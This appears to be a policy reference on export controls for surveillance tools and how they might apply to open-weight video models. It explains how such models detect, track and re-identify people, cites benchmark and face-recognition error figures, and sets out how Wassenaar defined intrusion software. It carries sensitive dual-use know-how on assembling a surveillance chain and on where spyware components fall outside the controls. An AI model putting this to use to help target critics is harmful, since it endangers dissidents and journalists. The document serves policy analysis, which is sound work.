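# Lessons from Surveillance Technology Export Controls for Releasing Capable Perception Models

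## How export controls on surveillance tools work and why they were adopted

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software, technical knowledge or services go to a foreign country or person. Governments long used these rules mainly for weapons and for dual-use items, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military or security uses. Since the early 2010s, governments have extended the rules to more surveillance technology, including equipment that intercepts phone calls, systems that search a country's internet traffic, and spyware that copies the contents of a phone. The aim is to keep these tools from governments that would use them against journalists, dissidents and other critics.

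Governments license this trade rather than ban it because the tools also have lawful uses. Police in many countries, for example, may legally intercept a suspect's calls. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) describe some surveillance products as legitimate tools for investigating crime and terrorism, but warn that repressive regimes can use the same products for serious human rights violations. A licensing official has to judge how a particular buyer is likely to use them.

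### One sale, from contract to licence

Suppose a company in Germany agrees to sell an IMSI-catcher to the police of a country outside the European Union. The device intercepts mobile phone traffic and tracks users' movements. (IMSI stands for International Mobile Subscriber Identity, a number that identifies the subscriber.) The company's checks follow the order in the *Brief Outline on Export Controls*, an older guide from Germany's licensing office, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). The EU has since replaced the regulation the guide was based on, but the basic sequence is the same.

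The company first checks for embargoes, which bar sales of certain goods to some countries, organisations and individuals whether or not the goods are on the control list. In its 2024 guidelines the Council pointed to EU sanctions on Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela that restricted exports of certain surveillance equipment. If no embargo applies, the company checks the control list, which describes the items that need an export licence by their technical features. The EU's list is Annex I of the dual-use regulation, which held about 650 items when BAFA wrote its guide. Entry 5A001.f covers equipment that extracts the content of calls or the identifiers of subscribers from wireless traffic, and the Council gives IMSI-catchers as an example, so the sale needs a licence. A sale to the police in another EU country generally would not, because most dual-use items move freely inside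 the Union.

The seller, rather than the police force buying the equipment, applies for the export licence. In Germany, the seller files online with BAFA, names a person responsible for its exports, and supplies technical documents and an end-use certificate in which the buyer declares what the equipment is for. BAFA decides within the federal government's political guidelines, according to its *Export Control* page, so licensing is as much a foreign-policy decision as a technical one. BAFA weighs Germany's commitments under international control agreements, any sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the buyer will pass the device on.

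For surveillance tools, the preamble of the current EU regulation directs officials to consider the risk of internal repression and serious human rights violations. They must also consider the EU's common position on arms exports, under which governments refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for repression. Human Rights Watch, in *Looking the Other Way* (2026), objects that a duty to "consider" a country's record is too weak to prevent sales that are likely to lead to abuse.

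An individual export licence covers a single transaction, but other approvals are broader. In Austria, according to the economy ministry's (BMWET) *Export Dual Use* page, one authorisation can cover a large project with several named users for up to four years, and a general licence approves a whole class of transactions in advance for any exporter who registers.

If BAFA refuses, the company cannot ship the product. According to the law firm owlaw's guide *Export permit rejected by German BAFA*, a seller who has promised to arrange the export usually cannot plead force majeure and is liable to the buyer for damages. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international agreement behind much of the EU list, report denials of certain dual-use items to one another every six months, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale.

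An American company with the same customer would face a stricter rule. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on dual-use exports. Their section *Communications intercepting devices; software and technology for communications intercepting devices* requires a licence to export a device to any destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom, if its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the regulations, generally approves applications from communications providers in the normal course of their business and from people working for US federal, state or local government. It generally denies other applications, so a company selling to foreign police on its own account would probably be refused.

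The American test is based on a device's design. The Bureau's examples of restricted devices include a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and a microphone disguised as a wristwatch. The parabolic microphones that broadcasters use at sports events are exempt, even though someone could eavesdrop with one.

### Who writes the rules

The control list that the German company consulted originates in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states on which arms and dual-use items each will control under its own law. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War body that its 17 members dissolved in March 1994 because its East–West focus was outdated. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page describes a small secretariat in Vienna, an annual plenary meeting, normally in December, and decisions by consensus. Members include the United States, Russia, India and every EU state except Cyprus.

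Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues, in *The export control regimes*, describe Wassenaar and the three other regimes, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology, as "politically binding". Member governments commit to controlling the listed items, but national and EU law makes those controls legally binding. The European Commission adds agreed changes to Annex I, which binds all 27 EU states. The Bureau of Industry and Security does the equivalent for the United States. National offices such as BAFA then decide individual licence applications.

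The latest changes took almost a year to become EU law. The plenary agreed them on 3 and 4 December 2025. The Commission announced its update of the EU list on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), and published it on 19 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide by the trade-software company AEB.

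Consensus also lets any one member block an addition. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. A growing number of states, and the EU itself, responded by adopting controls on those items without Wassenaar's agreement. EU states can also keep their own control lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that the Commission publishes these lists together, and that member states may then require licences for items on another state's list.

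The Arrangement's membership and its military purpose both matter for surveillance controls. China is not a member, and neither is Israel, home of NSO Group, which sells the Pegasus spyware, though Bauer and colleagues note that more and more non-members apply the lists anyway. Members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and to keep arms and related technology from terrorists, and the Arrangement's stated aims do not mention human rights. In December 2025, members took certain underwater vision systems off the list because they judged them to have no military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Spyware is hard to judge by military significance because its victims are often the buyer's own citizens.

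### Controls on an item, a use or a user

The IMSI-catcher needed a licence because of its technical features, regardless of who was buying it. This is an item control. An engineer can apply one using only the product's specifications, but new products appear faster than governments can agree on entries for them. Human Rights Watch points out that before 2021, cutting-edge surveillance technology could escape EU regulation until Wassenaar members had added it to their list.

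A use control depends on what the buyer intends to do with the product. Lawyers call it a catch-all control when it covers items that are not on the control list. The EU's oldest version, Article 4 of the dual-use regulation, can cover any product if the buyer wants it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Article 5, added in 2021, applies the idea to cyber-surveillance items, which EU law defines as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. Article 5 is therefore only partly a use control, since a product must meet this definition before the buyer's intentions matter.

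The licence duty under Article 5 can arise in two ways, with different thresholds. The authority may inform the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, in which case the exporter needs a licence. Or the exporter may itself become aware of such an intention, in which case it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. In the Council's reading, an exporter is "aware" only when it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A theoretical risk is not enough, but the exporter must have taken steps to find out. The Council suggests warning signs such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance, or a buyer within armed forces that have taken part in repression. Human Rights Watch considers the incentives a weak point, because the company that has to report the danger also loses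 the sale.

A user control restricts supply to named people or organisations. EU counter-terrorism sanctions, for example, ban the supply of almost all goods, dual-use or not, to listed people and groups. The US Entity List is narrower. It names foreign companies and bodies to which exporters may not send controlled US items without a licence. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, then chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, favoured this approach for hacking tools. "Rather than define tools, define the buyers," he argued in Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers*. He reasoned that security researchers need the same tools as the police and criminals, and that a control on buyers would leave the researchers alone. But officials can only list buyers they already know about, and a listed buyer can try to purchase through someone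 who is not listed.

### Why governments added surveillance tools

Controls on eavesdropping equipment predate the scandals that made them prominent. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for devices primarily useful for secret interception, to protect privacy and to keep the devices from terrorists and others who would use intercepted communications unlawfully. Around 2011, concern shifted to a different kind of customer.

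During the Arab Spring, the uprisings across North Africa and the Middle East that began in late 2010, reporters traced Western surveillance equipment to several of the region's most repressive governments. The Libyan case affected the law most directly. The Council writes that the Libyan regime's use of interception tools showed that governments could deploy them on a mass scale, and that this "spurred" the 2012 control on telecommunication interception systems, which now covers IMSI-catchers. The French company Amesys became the best-known supplier, and French prosecutors later pursued four of its executives over abuses in Libya and Egypt. The executives deny the charges.

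FinFisher, spyware made by Gamma International, could take contacts, messages, photos and location data from a phone and record its calls. In 2012, security researchers found that the United Arab Emirates had used it, along with software from the Italian company Hacking Team, against the activist Ahmed Mansoor. In 2013, researchers published evidence that FinFisher had reached the governments of Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, among others. Gamma denied at the time that the products they had identified were FinFisher, and this kind of evidence is usually less clear than a sales contract.

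A coalition of privacy and human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch, pressed governments to act. The European Parliament's foreign affairs committee had asked in 2012 for new rules on exports used for mass surveillance, tracking and breaking into private conversations. According to Roll Call, British and French officials sought broad restrictions through conventional arms-control channels in 2013. Late that year, Wassenaar members added two groups of items to the list, one for intrusion software and one for network surveillance systems. The exact wording of these additions later caused a long dispute.

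Hacking Team's Ethiopian case came slightly too late to explain that decision. Human Rights Watch documented in 2014 that the Ethiopian government had used the company's Remote Control System, which gives live access to computers and phones, against journalists and opposition members living abroad. The case was part of the second wave of pressure, which led to the EU's 2021 regulation. That reform, begun in 2011, introduced the Article 5 control and required the Commission to report publicly on surveillance licences. Human Rights Watch took part in the campaign, so its account is not neutral, but the Council's account, written by the governments that grant the licences, is consistent with it on Libya.

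### From selling to publishing

In each of these cases, a company made a deal with a government customer, and the licensing system depends on such a deal. The seller applies for a license, the buyer signs a certificate, and officials can stop the shipment.

Software can also cross borders without a deal. BAFA treats putting controlled software on the internet as an export once people outside the EU can access it, whether or not anyone does. However, export rules generally exempt what is already public. This exemption matters a great deal for artificial intelligence because developers of perception models, which are AI models that interpret images, video or sound, often release them as open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and then run and modify the model. Such a model might find one person in many hours of footage and follow them from scene to scene,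 which is part of what a police surveillance system does.

When a developer releases a capable video model for free download, nobody signs an end-use certificate. An item control could still cover the model in principle, since officials can describe it by its technical features. A use control is hard to apply if the developer never learns what the downloader plans, and a user control is hard to apply if nobody checks who the downloader is. The question is how much of the experience with spyware and interception equipment since 2013 applies to such a model, and what developers and governments should do where it does not.

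## What open-weight video models can do with footage of people

A system that finds one person in a city's camera footage detects the people in each frame, follows them as they move, recognises them when they reappear on another camera, stores the results in searchable form and answers an operator's questions. Open-weight models can now do each of these things, though with very uneven accuracy. Identifying the person by name also requires a database of known people, which the model's developer does not have to supply.

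### From video frames to alerts

A detector marks where the people are in a single frame, usually with a box or an outline around each one. Many older detectors could find only a fixed set of categories, such as "person" or "car", but newer ones accept a description. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that Meta released openly. It takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or an example image, and finds, outlines and follows every match in a video. The paper reports that the model doubled the accuracy of earlier systems on this task.

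A tracker links these detections from frame to frame. It gives each person a number, and if it works, person 7 in the first frame is still person 7 a minute later. Trackers often lose people who walk behind a pillar, or swap the numbers of two people who cross paths.

Tracking ends when someone leaves the picture, so the system needs another way to recognise a person who comes back. A neural network converts each image of a person into a vector, a list of numbers (often several hundred) representing their appearance. Developers train the network so that images of the same person produce more similar vectors than images of different people. Meta's DINO models are general-purpose models that turn images into vectors, and other developers build more specialised tools on top of them.

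The usual way to compare two vectors, a and b, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a woman on camera A might produce (3, 4) and a woman on camera B might produce (4, 3). Their similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If a man on camera B produced (4, −3), his similarity to the woman on camera A would be (12 − 12) / 25, or 0.

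The operator chooses a similarity threshold, perhaps 0.8, and the system treats any two images that score above it as the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Some strangers look more alike than two images of one person taken in different light, so no threshold removes both kinds of error.

Vision-language models can answer plain-language questions about images or video, replying in text. They divide their input into small units called tokens, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens they can handle at once. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for which about two hours of video at one frame per second filled a window of one million tokens. At that rate, ten hours would need about five million. Alibaba's newest open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has a window of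 just over one million, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

A system for long footage therefore works through the video in pieces and saves what it finds, such as descriptions, vectors and times, for later searches. It can also return to the original video when a question needs more detail, as the system in *VideoNexus* (Long, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does. In that system, one model plans the search without receiving the video itself. It uses separate model calls to scan the whole recording for up to eight promising intervals, and then to inspect chosen intervals closely. For one question about a 61-minute video, those calls processed 162,824 tokens, while the planner received only 982 tokens of written findings and a sheet of six frames.

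According to the instructions for the scan, a sparse sample cannot show that something is absent. When an operator asks whether a man entered a station, the answer "no" may mean only that he did not appear in the sampled frames.

An alert is a query that the operator enters once and the system applies to all new footage, such as "tell me when anyone climbs this fence" or "tell me when this person appears". The same model can therefore support both searching old recordings and monitoring live video.

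### Recognising a person and naming a person

Re-identification means recognising the same person in different clips or on different cameras, without necessarily knowing their name. Biometric identification means finding out who someone is by comparing their face, gait or other bodily features with a database.

Re-identification and identification can use the same comparison of vectors. Re-identification software compares an image with a gallery, a stored collection of earlier images, which might carry labels such as "camera 4, 10:15". If the gallery consists of passport photographs with names attached, the same comparison identifies the person. A developer can therefore release a model that contains no names, and someone else can use it for identification by adding a gallery with names. SapiensID, one of the leading re-identification models, handles faces and bodies in a single network.

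Re-identification can also expose a person without any such database. If a system follows an unnamed man from a protest to his home, the police may be able to identify him from the address.

### Scores on long video

LVBench, a widely used test of long-video understanding, has 1,549 four-choice questions about 103 YouTube videos. The videos total 117 hours and average about 68 minutes, according to *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026). The questions cover, for example, who or what appears, what happens and when.

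The best open-weight models scored between 70% and 75% on it in early 2026. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported scores of about 71% to 74% for its Qwen3.5 models. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports 71.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 71.6% for its own model of the same size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active at a time, so it needs less computing power than its total size suggests. Qwen3.5-9B, with only 9 billion parameters, scored 70.0%.

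Google's closed Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 73.8% in the same comparison, so open-weight models had nearly caught up with it. Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash has since moved ahead. Long and colleagues measured 85.0% when they gave it the whole video in one pass and 88.6% with their planning system, at about 14 cents per question. They also gave the model the soundtrack, so these scores are not exactly comparable with the open-weight ones.

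LVBench scores overstate how well models understand video, because many of the questions can be answered without it. Long and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash the questions without the videos, and it got 40.5% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The videos were published on YouTube and are unlike footage from a fixed camera, which can run for ten hours with almost nothing happening. Every question also has a correct answer among its four choices, whereas most of the footage an alert system processes contains nothing it should report.

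The Qwen3-VL report describes another test, in which the model had to find one distinctive frame inserted into a long video and answer a question about it. The model succeeded every time in videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours, which shows that it can find information throughout its window. A distinctive frame is much easier to find than one small figure in a crowd, though, and at one frame per second a person who crosses the view in three seconds appears in only about three frames.

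Models score much lower on harder tests. *Open-OmniCoach* (2026) lists scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from 2025, of 71.4% on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, but 35.7% on that test's second version and 8.2% at the third level of another test, VideoZeroBench. A seller could truthfully quote any of these figures.

Other people can improve an open-weight model after its release. *Open-OmniCoach* reports that training the open-weight Qwen3-Omni further, to gather evidence step by step, raised its LVBench score by 13.3 percentage points from 50.2%. New software around a model can also help, without changes to its weights. In *SleuthVLM* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, running as an agent that investigates a video in several steps, beat the strongest open model that processes sound and video together by an average of 13.4 points across four tests. But Qwen3-Omni scored 12.2 points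 lower as an agent than when it answered in a single pass.

Most of these scores come from models at least one generation older than Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in December 2026, so open-weight models are probably more capable now.

### Scores on tracking and re-identification

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle released Molmo 2, a family of open-weight models that can answer questions about a video, point to objects and follow them, in December 2025. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI rivals Google, Meta and OpenAI* reports that Molmo 2 beat Google's closed Gemini 3 at video tracking in Ai2's tests. The technical paper, *Molmo2* (2026), ranks it first among non-proprietary models on tests with short videos, but behind the best open-weight models on some other tests. Ai2 released Molmo 3 on 3 December 2026. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) explains that the new family adds an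 understanding of three-dimensional scenes and keeps Molmo 2's general video abilities.

Researchers often measure tracking with HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 that combines whether the software finds the targets and whether it keeps the same number on each target over time. *MolmoPoint* (2026) reports that Molmo2-8B scored 83.0 on animals, 63.5 on dancers, 54.8 on sports and 48.0 on people. The paper's figures do not explain the gap, but people in ordinary scenes often block one another from view and wear similar clothes, which makes swapped numbers more likely. A general-purpose model that follows animals well may therefore be much worse at following people, which is the task a police force would want. HOTA scores each video separately, so it does not measure whether a system recognises the same person on a second camera.

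The best recent evidence on how well open-weight models can re-identify people across recordings comes from *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026). The paper studies the hardest version of the task, in which people change clothes between recordings. Its test, CHIRLA, uses video of 22 people filmed by seven cameras in one office over seven months. Two specialised re-identification models, DIFFER and SapiensID, first ranked the gallery images by similarity to the person being searched for. They disagreed about the best match in about 60% of searches, and in those cases Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose open-weight model, reordered a shortlist of up to 16 images.

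The researchers did not train Qwen or either specialised model on the test footage. The table gives the rank-1 score, the percentage of searches in which the top result is the right person.

| Situation | SapiensID alone | With Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Person reappears in the same session | 65.5 | 77.4 |
| Another camera, same session | 61.3 | 76.1 |
| Another day | 35.5 | 46.9 |
| Another camera, another day | 43.4 | 57.0 |
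| Average | 51.4 | 64.4 |

A free, general-purpose model from Alibaba was better than specialised software at searching footage for a person in every situation tested. It did this on two graphics processors, so a small company could use the method. However, the wrong person came first in about a third of searches, and in about half when the recordings came from different days.

Vision-language models are too slow to compare a person with every image in a large gallery, so specialised models still have to produce the shortlist. The accuracy of these specialised models depends heavily on the footage. SapiensID's mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks all the correct images near the top, was 72.6% on one set of images in which people had changed clothes and 17.8% on another. A developer who tests a model on one set of cameras therefore learns little about how it will perform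 on someone else's.

CHIRLA has 22 people, whereas a city has hundreds of thousands and therefore more lookalikes. It is also a closed test, meaning that the right person is always in the gallery. On a street, most people who pass a camera are not the person the police want, and a closed test cannot measure how often the system would wrongly pick out one of them.

### Searching for a name

The most authoritative public figures on face identification come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests how well algorithms submitted by companies find one face in a large gallery. Most of these algorithms are commercial products rather than open-weight models, but a company building a surveillance system could buy one and connect it to a free video model.

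NIST measures misses in two ways. The rank-one miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that do not rank the right person first. It suits investigators who review the results by hand. The false negative identification rate also counts a miss when the right person's score falls below a threshold. NIST reports it with the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still produce a match. These last two rates are the relevant ones for automatic alerts.

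In 2019, NIST reported that the best face recognition algorithms had rank-one miss rates approaching 0.1% in galleries of 12 million people, given good portrait photographs. It also reported that in at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. NIST (2021) showed that misses rise with the time between the two photographs.

Results have continued to improve. In July 2024, the Japanese company NEC had a false negative rate of 0.15% at a false positive rate of one per 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2025, the American company ROC had a rank-one miss rate of "just below 0.001 percent" in a gallery of 1.6 million, according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance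 in NIST tests*. The outlet probably printed a fraction as a percentage. If so, the rate is just under 0.1%, which fits the other results.

In the newest round, from August 2026, the French company IDEMIA ranked first in a search of 12 million identities and cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% from its 2025 entry, according to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*. That reduction is IDEMIA's own figure and is relative, so a 40% cut from a miss rate of 0.15%, for example, would leave 0.09%.

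These figures mostly come from police portraits, visa photographs and border kiosks, where people face the camera. A ceiling camera sees faces at an angle, in motion and in poor light, so a system that relies on street cameras would have a higher error rate than NIST's best results.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 people pass a set of cameras and 10 of them are on a watchlist. If the system catches 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

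- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts are correct, which is less than 1%. Checking them all would take an officer about 84 hours at five minutes each.

Catching more of the people on the list would hardly help, because a system that found all ten would still produce 1,000 false alerts. Lowering the false positive rate matters far more. At 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alerts for the 9 true ones, and at 0.001% about 10. The 0.1% in this example is the rate at which ID Tech Wire reported NEC's result, so it is realistic for an excellent algorithm working with good photographs.

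The system's alerts are more often correct when people on the list make up a larger share of the crowd. Suppose 5,000 people attend a demonstration and 200 of them are in a police database of activists. The same system would flag 180 of the activists and about 5 other people, so 97% of its alerts would be correct. A system that is nearly useless for finding ten fugitives in a city can therefore work well for identifying dissidents at a protest.

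### Ordinary uses of the same functions

Most uses of video models are unrelated to policing. A care home could use one to alert staff when a resident falls, and the model would need to detect and describe the fall but not identify the resident. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists traffic cameras, shop stock tracking, safety monitoring and robots among the applications for models such as Molmo 2.

Other legitimate uses need more of the chain. In a demonstration for GeekWire, Ai2's researchers showed Molmo 2 a football clip and asked what defensive mistake had led to a goal. The model pointed to a failure to clear the ball. An analyst who wants each player's movements over a whole match needs tracking, plus re-identification whenever a player leaves the picture and returns. A film editor who wants every shot of one actor also needs re-identification. Alibaba promotes its Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash model for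 video editing and film production, as the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *阿里发布 Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 全模态模型*.

Ai2's *How Molmo 2's open release helped an MIT researcher rethink fish tracking* describes how Kai Van Brunt, a visiting student at MIT, adapted the video model Molmo 2 to follow salmon in underwater sonar footage, which looks very different from the videos Ai2 used for training. The adapted model, which is still a research project, performed about as well as a specialised fish-tracking system, though results varied between rivers. Van Brunt then taught it to correct some of its mistakes when a user described them. This was possible because Ai2 had published the weights and code, and because the model was small enough to retrain. A company that wanted to adapt the model to police cameras would have the same advantages.

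Work against abusive governments overlaps most closely with surveillance. Investigators who document war crimes may have thousands of hours of phone video and need to find the few minutes that show an attack. To establish who was responsible, they may have to follow one officer from clip to clip and then identify him. This is nearly the same task as finding a protester, so removing re-identification from a model would also make it less useful to the investigators.

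### The example model

The rest of this reference tests each rule on one invented case, called the example model. A US company trains an open-weight video model and posts the weights on a public website, where anyone can download them without giving a name or a reason. The model takes ten hours of footage, follows people across cameras, answers questions in plain language and raises alerts when a described person or event appears. It contains no names or database of faces. The company advertises it for uses such as sport, film and care.

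In this case, an integrator (a company that combines other firms' components into a working system) in another country downloads the model and builds a surveillance system for that country's police. The police use it to find and identify critics of the government. The developer has no contract with the integrator or the police and does not know about the project.

| Component | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
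| Model that detects, follows and re-identifies people, answers questions and raises alerts | US developer, as a free download |
| Cameras and footage | Police |
| Software that connects the cameras, stores results and sends alerts to officers | Integrator |
| Face-matching algorithm | Integrator, from a commercial supplier |
| Database of names and photographs | Police |

The example assumes somewhat more capability than published tests show. Open-weight models perform every function in the first row, but ten hours is several times longer than the videos in LVBench, and re-identification across days still fails often. It also assumes that the developer has combined these functions in one package that works well enough for a police force to buy.

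Open-weight release is already common. Anyone may download and modify Qwen4-35B-A3B and sell products based on it, and TechNode notes that it works with software for running models locally. An integrator who runs a model locally sends the developer no footage or questions, so the developer cannot see how the model is being used. Adapting the model has also become easier. Its download page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, offers a prompt that users can paste into a coding agent to retrain the model on their own data.

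In the example for the EU's rules, the developer is a company in the EU. The model, the integrator and the police customer stay the same, and all are outside the EU.

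## How the 2013 controls defined surveillance and intrusion tools

In December 2013, Wassenaar members added two entries to their control list, one for systems that run spyware and one for systems that monitor a country's internet traffic. Neither entry covers camera footage, so neither applies to the example model. But anyone writing a control on video models would face the same problem as the drafters of these entries, who needed a technical description that would cover a secret police force's tools but not ordinary software that works in much the same way.

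### The British and French proposals

Britain proposed the entry on spyware and France the entry on internet monitoring. Both governments had drawn particular criticism for letting companies sell such tools to authoritarian states, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* gives the British title as "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled attacker who stays hidden in a network for a long time, so the title suggests that Britain was worried about hacking in general as well as repression. A British official's slides in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) also suggest this, since they list attacks by criminals and by states, and then the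 commercial hacking toolkits that police forces buy.

In March 2013, France's foreign minister told a member of parliament that systems for monitoring whole countries did not belong on the Wassenaar control list, because companies built them from consumer products and they had no military use. But by June, according to the ministry's answer in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 24328*, France had asked its Wassenaar partners to add them. The ministry said it wanted to keep the technology from regimes that might use it against people's fundamental rights.

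### What counts as intrusion software

The British entry depends on a defined term, "intrusion software". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), which contains the 2013 wording, sets two conditions, each with two alternatives:

(evades monitoring OR defeats protection) AND (takes or changes data OR runs outside instructions)

Software meets the evasion condition if its developers "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. Sandboxing, one such countermeasure, confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the device. Software meets the action condition if it extracts data from the device, modifies data on it, or changes a program's normal execution path so that the program carries out instructions from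 outside.

FinSpy, the FinFisher program that runs on a victim's phone, meets both conditions for intrusion software because it hides from antivirus software and copies messages. A backup program also copies messages, but it does not hide, so it is not intrusion software. Some critics read the definition too broadly because they overlook the evasion condition. For example, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) notes that a firewall extracts data from a network, but it normally has no need to evade anything.

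The definition excludes three groups of software that can behave like spyware:

- hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), debuggers and reverse-engineering tools
- digital rights management software, which restricts copying of films, music and other products
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device

The last group includes programs for finding a lost laptop, and a spyware company might try to relabel its product as one of these. *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Collin Anderson's paper for the digital-rights group Access Now, argues that this is unlikely to work, because an owner looking for a laptop doesn't need software that hides from the laptop's antivirus program.

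"Specially designed" is a legal test that limits a control to items made for the controlled purpose. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* notes that most countries had not defined the term. Under the American definition, which Anderson reproduces, an item qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function, so software that is merely useful for that function does not qualify.

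### Controlling the tools around the spyware

The entry did not require a licence for intrusion software itself. It covered three kinds of item connected with it:

- **4.A.5:** systems, equipment and components for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software
- **4.D.4:** software for the same four activities
- **4.E.1.c:** technology for developing intrusion software

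Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 apply only to items that someone has specially designed or modified for these activities. Entry 4.E.1.c has no such limit.

The British slides give two reasons for leaving out the spyware itself. Each copy is different, so spyware is hard to describe in a list, and anyone who took an infected computer abroad might be breaking export law. Officials involved in the drafting also told Privacy International that a control on malware would stop researchers and antivirus companies from sending each other samples.

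The drafters mainly targeted the commercial systems that police and intelligence agencies buy. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they wanted to restrict products such as FinFisher, but not exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a device.

Officials were less consistent about penetration-testing software, which security firms use to attack a client's network with permission. They told Privacy International that they had never meant to control legitimate security research tools, but the Wassenaar Arrangement slides give penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item, along with a police malware toolkit. The same slides list malware samples, bug bounty reports (descriptions of flaws that companies pay outsiders to find) and open-source penetration-testing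 software as uncontrolled.

### A spyware server and a researcher's exploit

A company that sells FinFisher to a foreign police force needs a licence under this entry for everything in the package except FinSpy, the part that infects phones. FinSpy is excluded because it is intrusion software.

| Product | What it does | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy Master | Collects data from infected devices | 4.D.4 as software, 4.A.5 as equipment |
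| FinSpy Agent | Lets officers choose targets and configure the spyware | 4.D.4 |
| FinFly ISP | Sits inside an internet provider and inserts spyware into customers' downloads | 4.A.5 |

Anderson's classifications show why the drafters could leave the spyware out of the controls and still restrict its sale. FinSpy would be of little use to a police force without a server or console.

FinFisher also fell outside a general exemption for software that anyone can buy from stock and install without substantial help from the supplier. The company sold only to government agencies, for at least €1,170 per target device, and its customers needed a lot of help. A contract to install FinFly ISP in Oman included 45 days of work by a partner company. BlackShades, spyware that anyone could buy for $40, qualified for the exemption, even though attackers linked to governments had used it against dissidents.

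Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and writes a short program to prove that the flaw is dangerous. The program escapes the browser's sandbox and opens the computer's calculator. Although harmless, it meets both conditions for intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and runs outside instructions. She still needs no licence to email the program to a colleague abroad, because the entry does not control intrusion software itself. Anderson reached the same conclusion about exploits in general, but for a different reason. He argued that an exploit is only one means of getting past protection, and neither operates nor delivers spyware.

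Her position is less clear if she also sends a tool that launches the exploit or communicates with it. That tool might count as software for "delivery", and Just Security doubted whether anyone could separate a security tester's rootkit from the code that installs it. The same problem affects programs that write exploits automatically, which researchers use to find the most dangerous flaws and fix them first. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) observed in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security…* that such programs literally generate intrusion software.

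Bratus and colleagues also argued that the definition covers Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to monitor and repair running software by changing its execution path. This example is weaker, because changing the execution path meets only the definition's action condition, and Detours is not obviously designed to evade protection.

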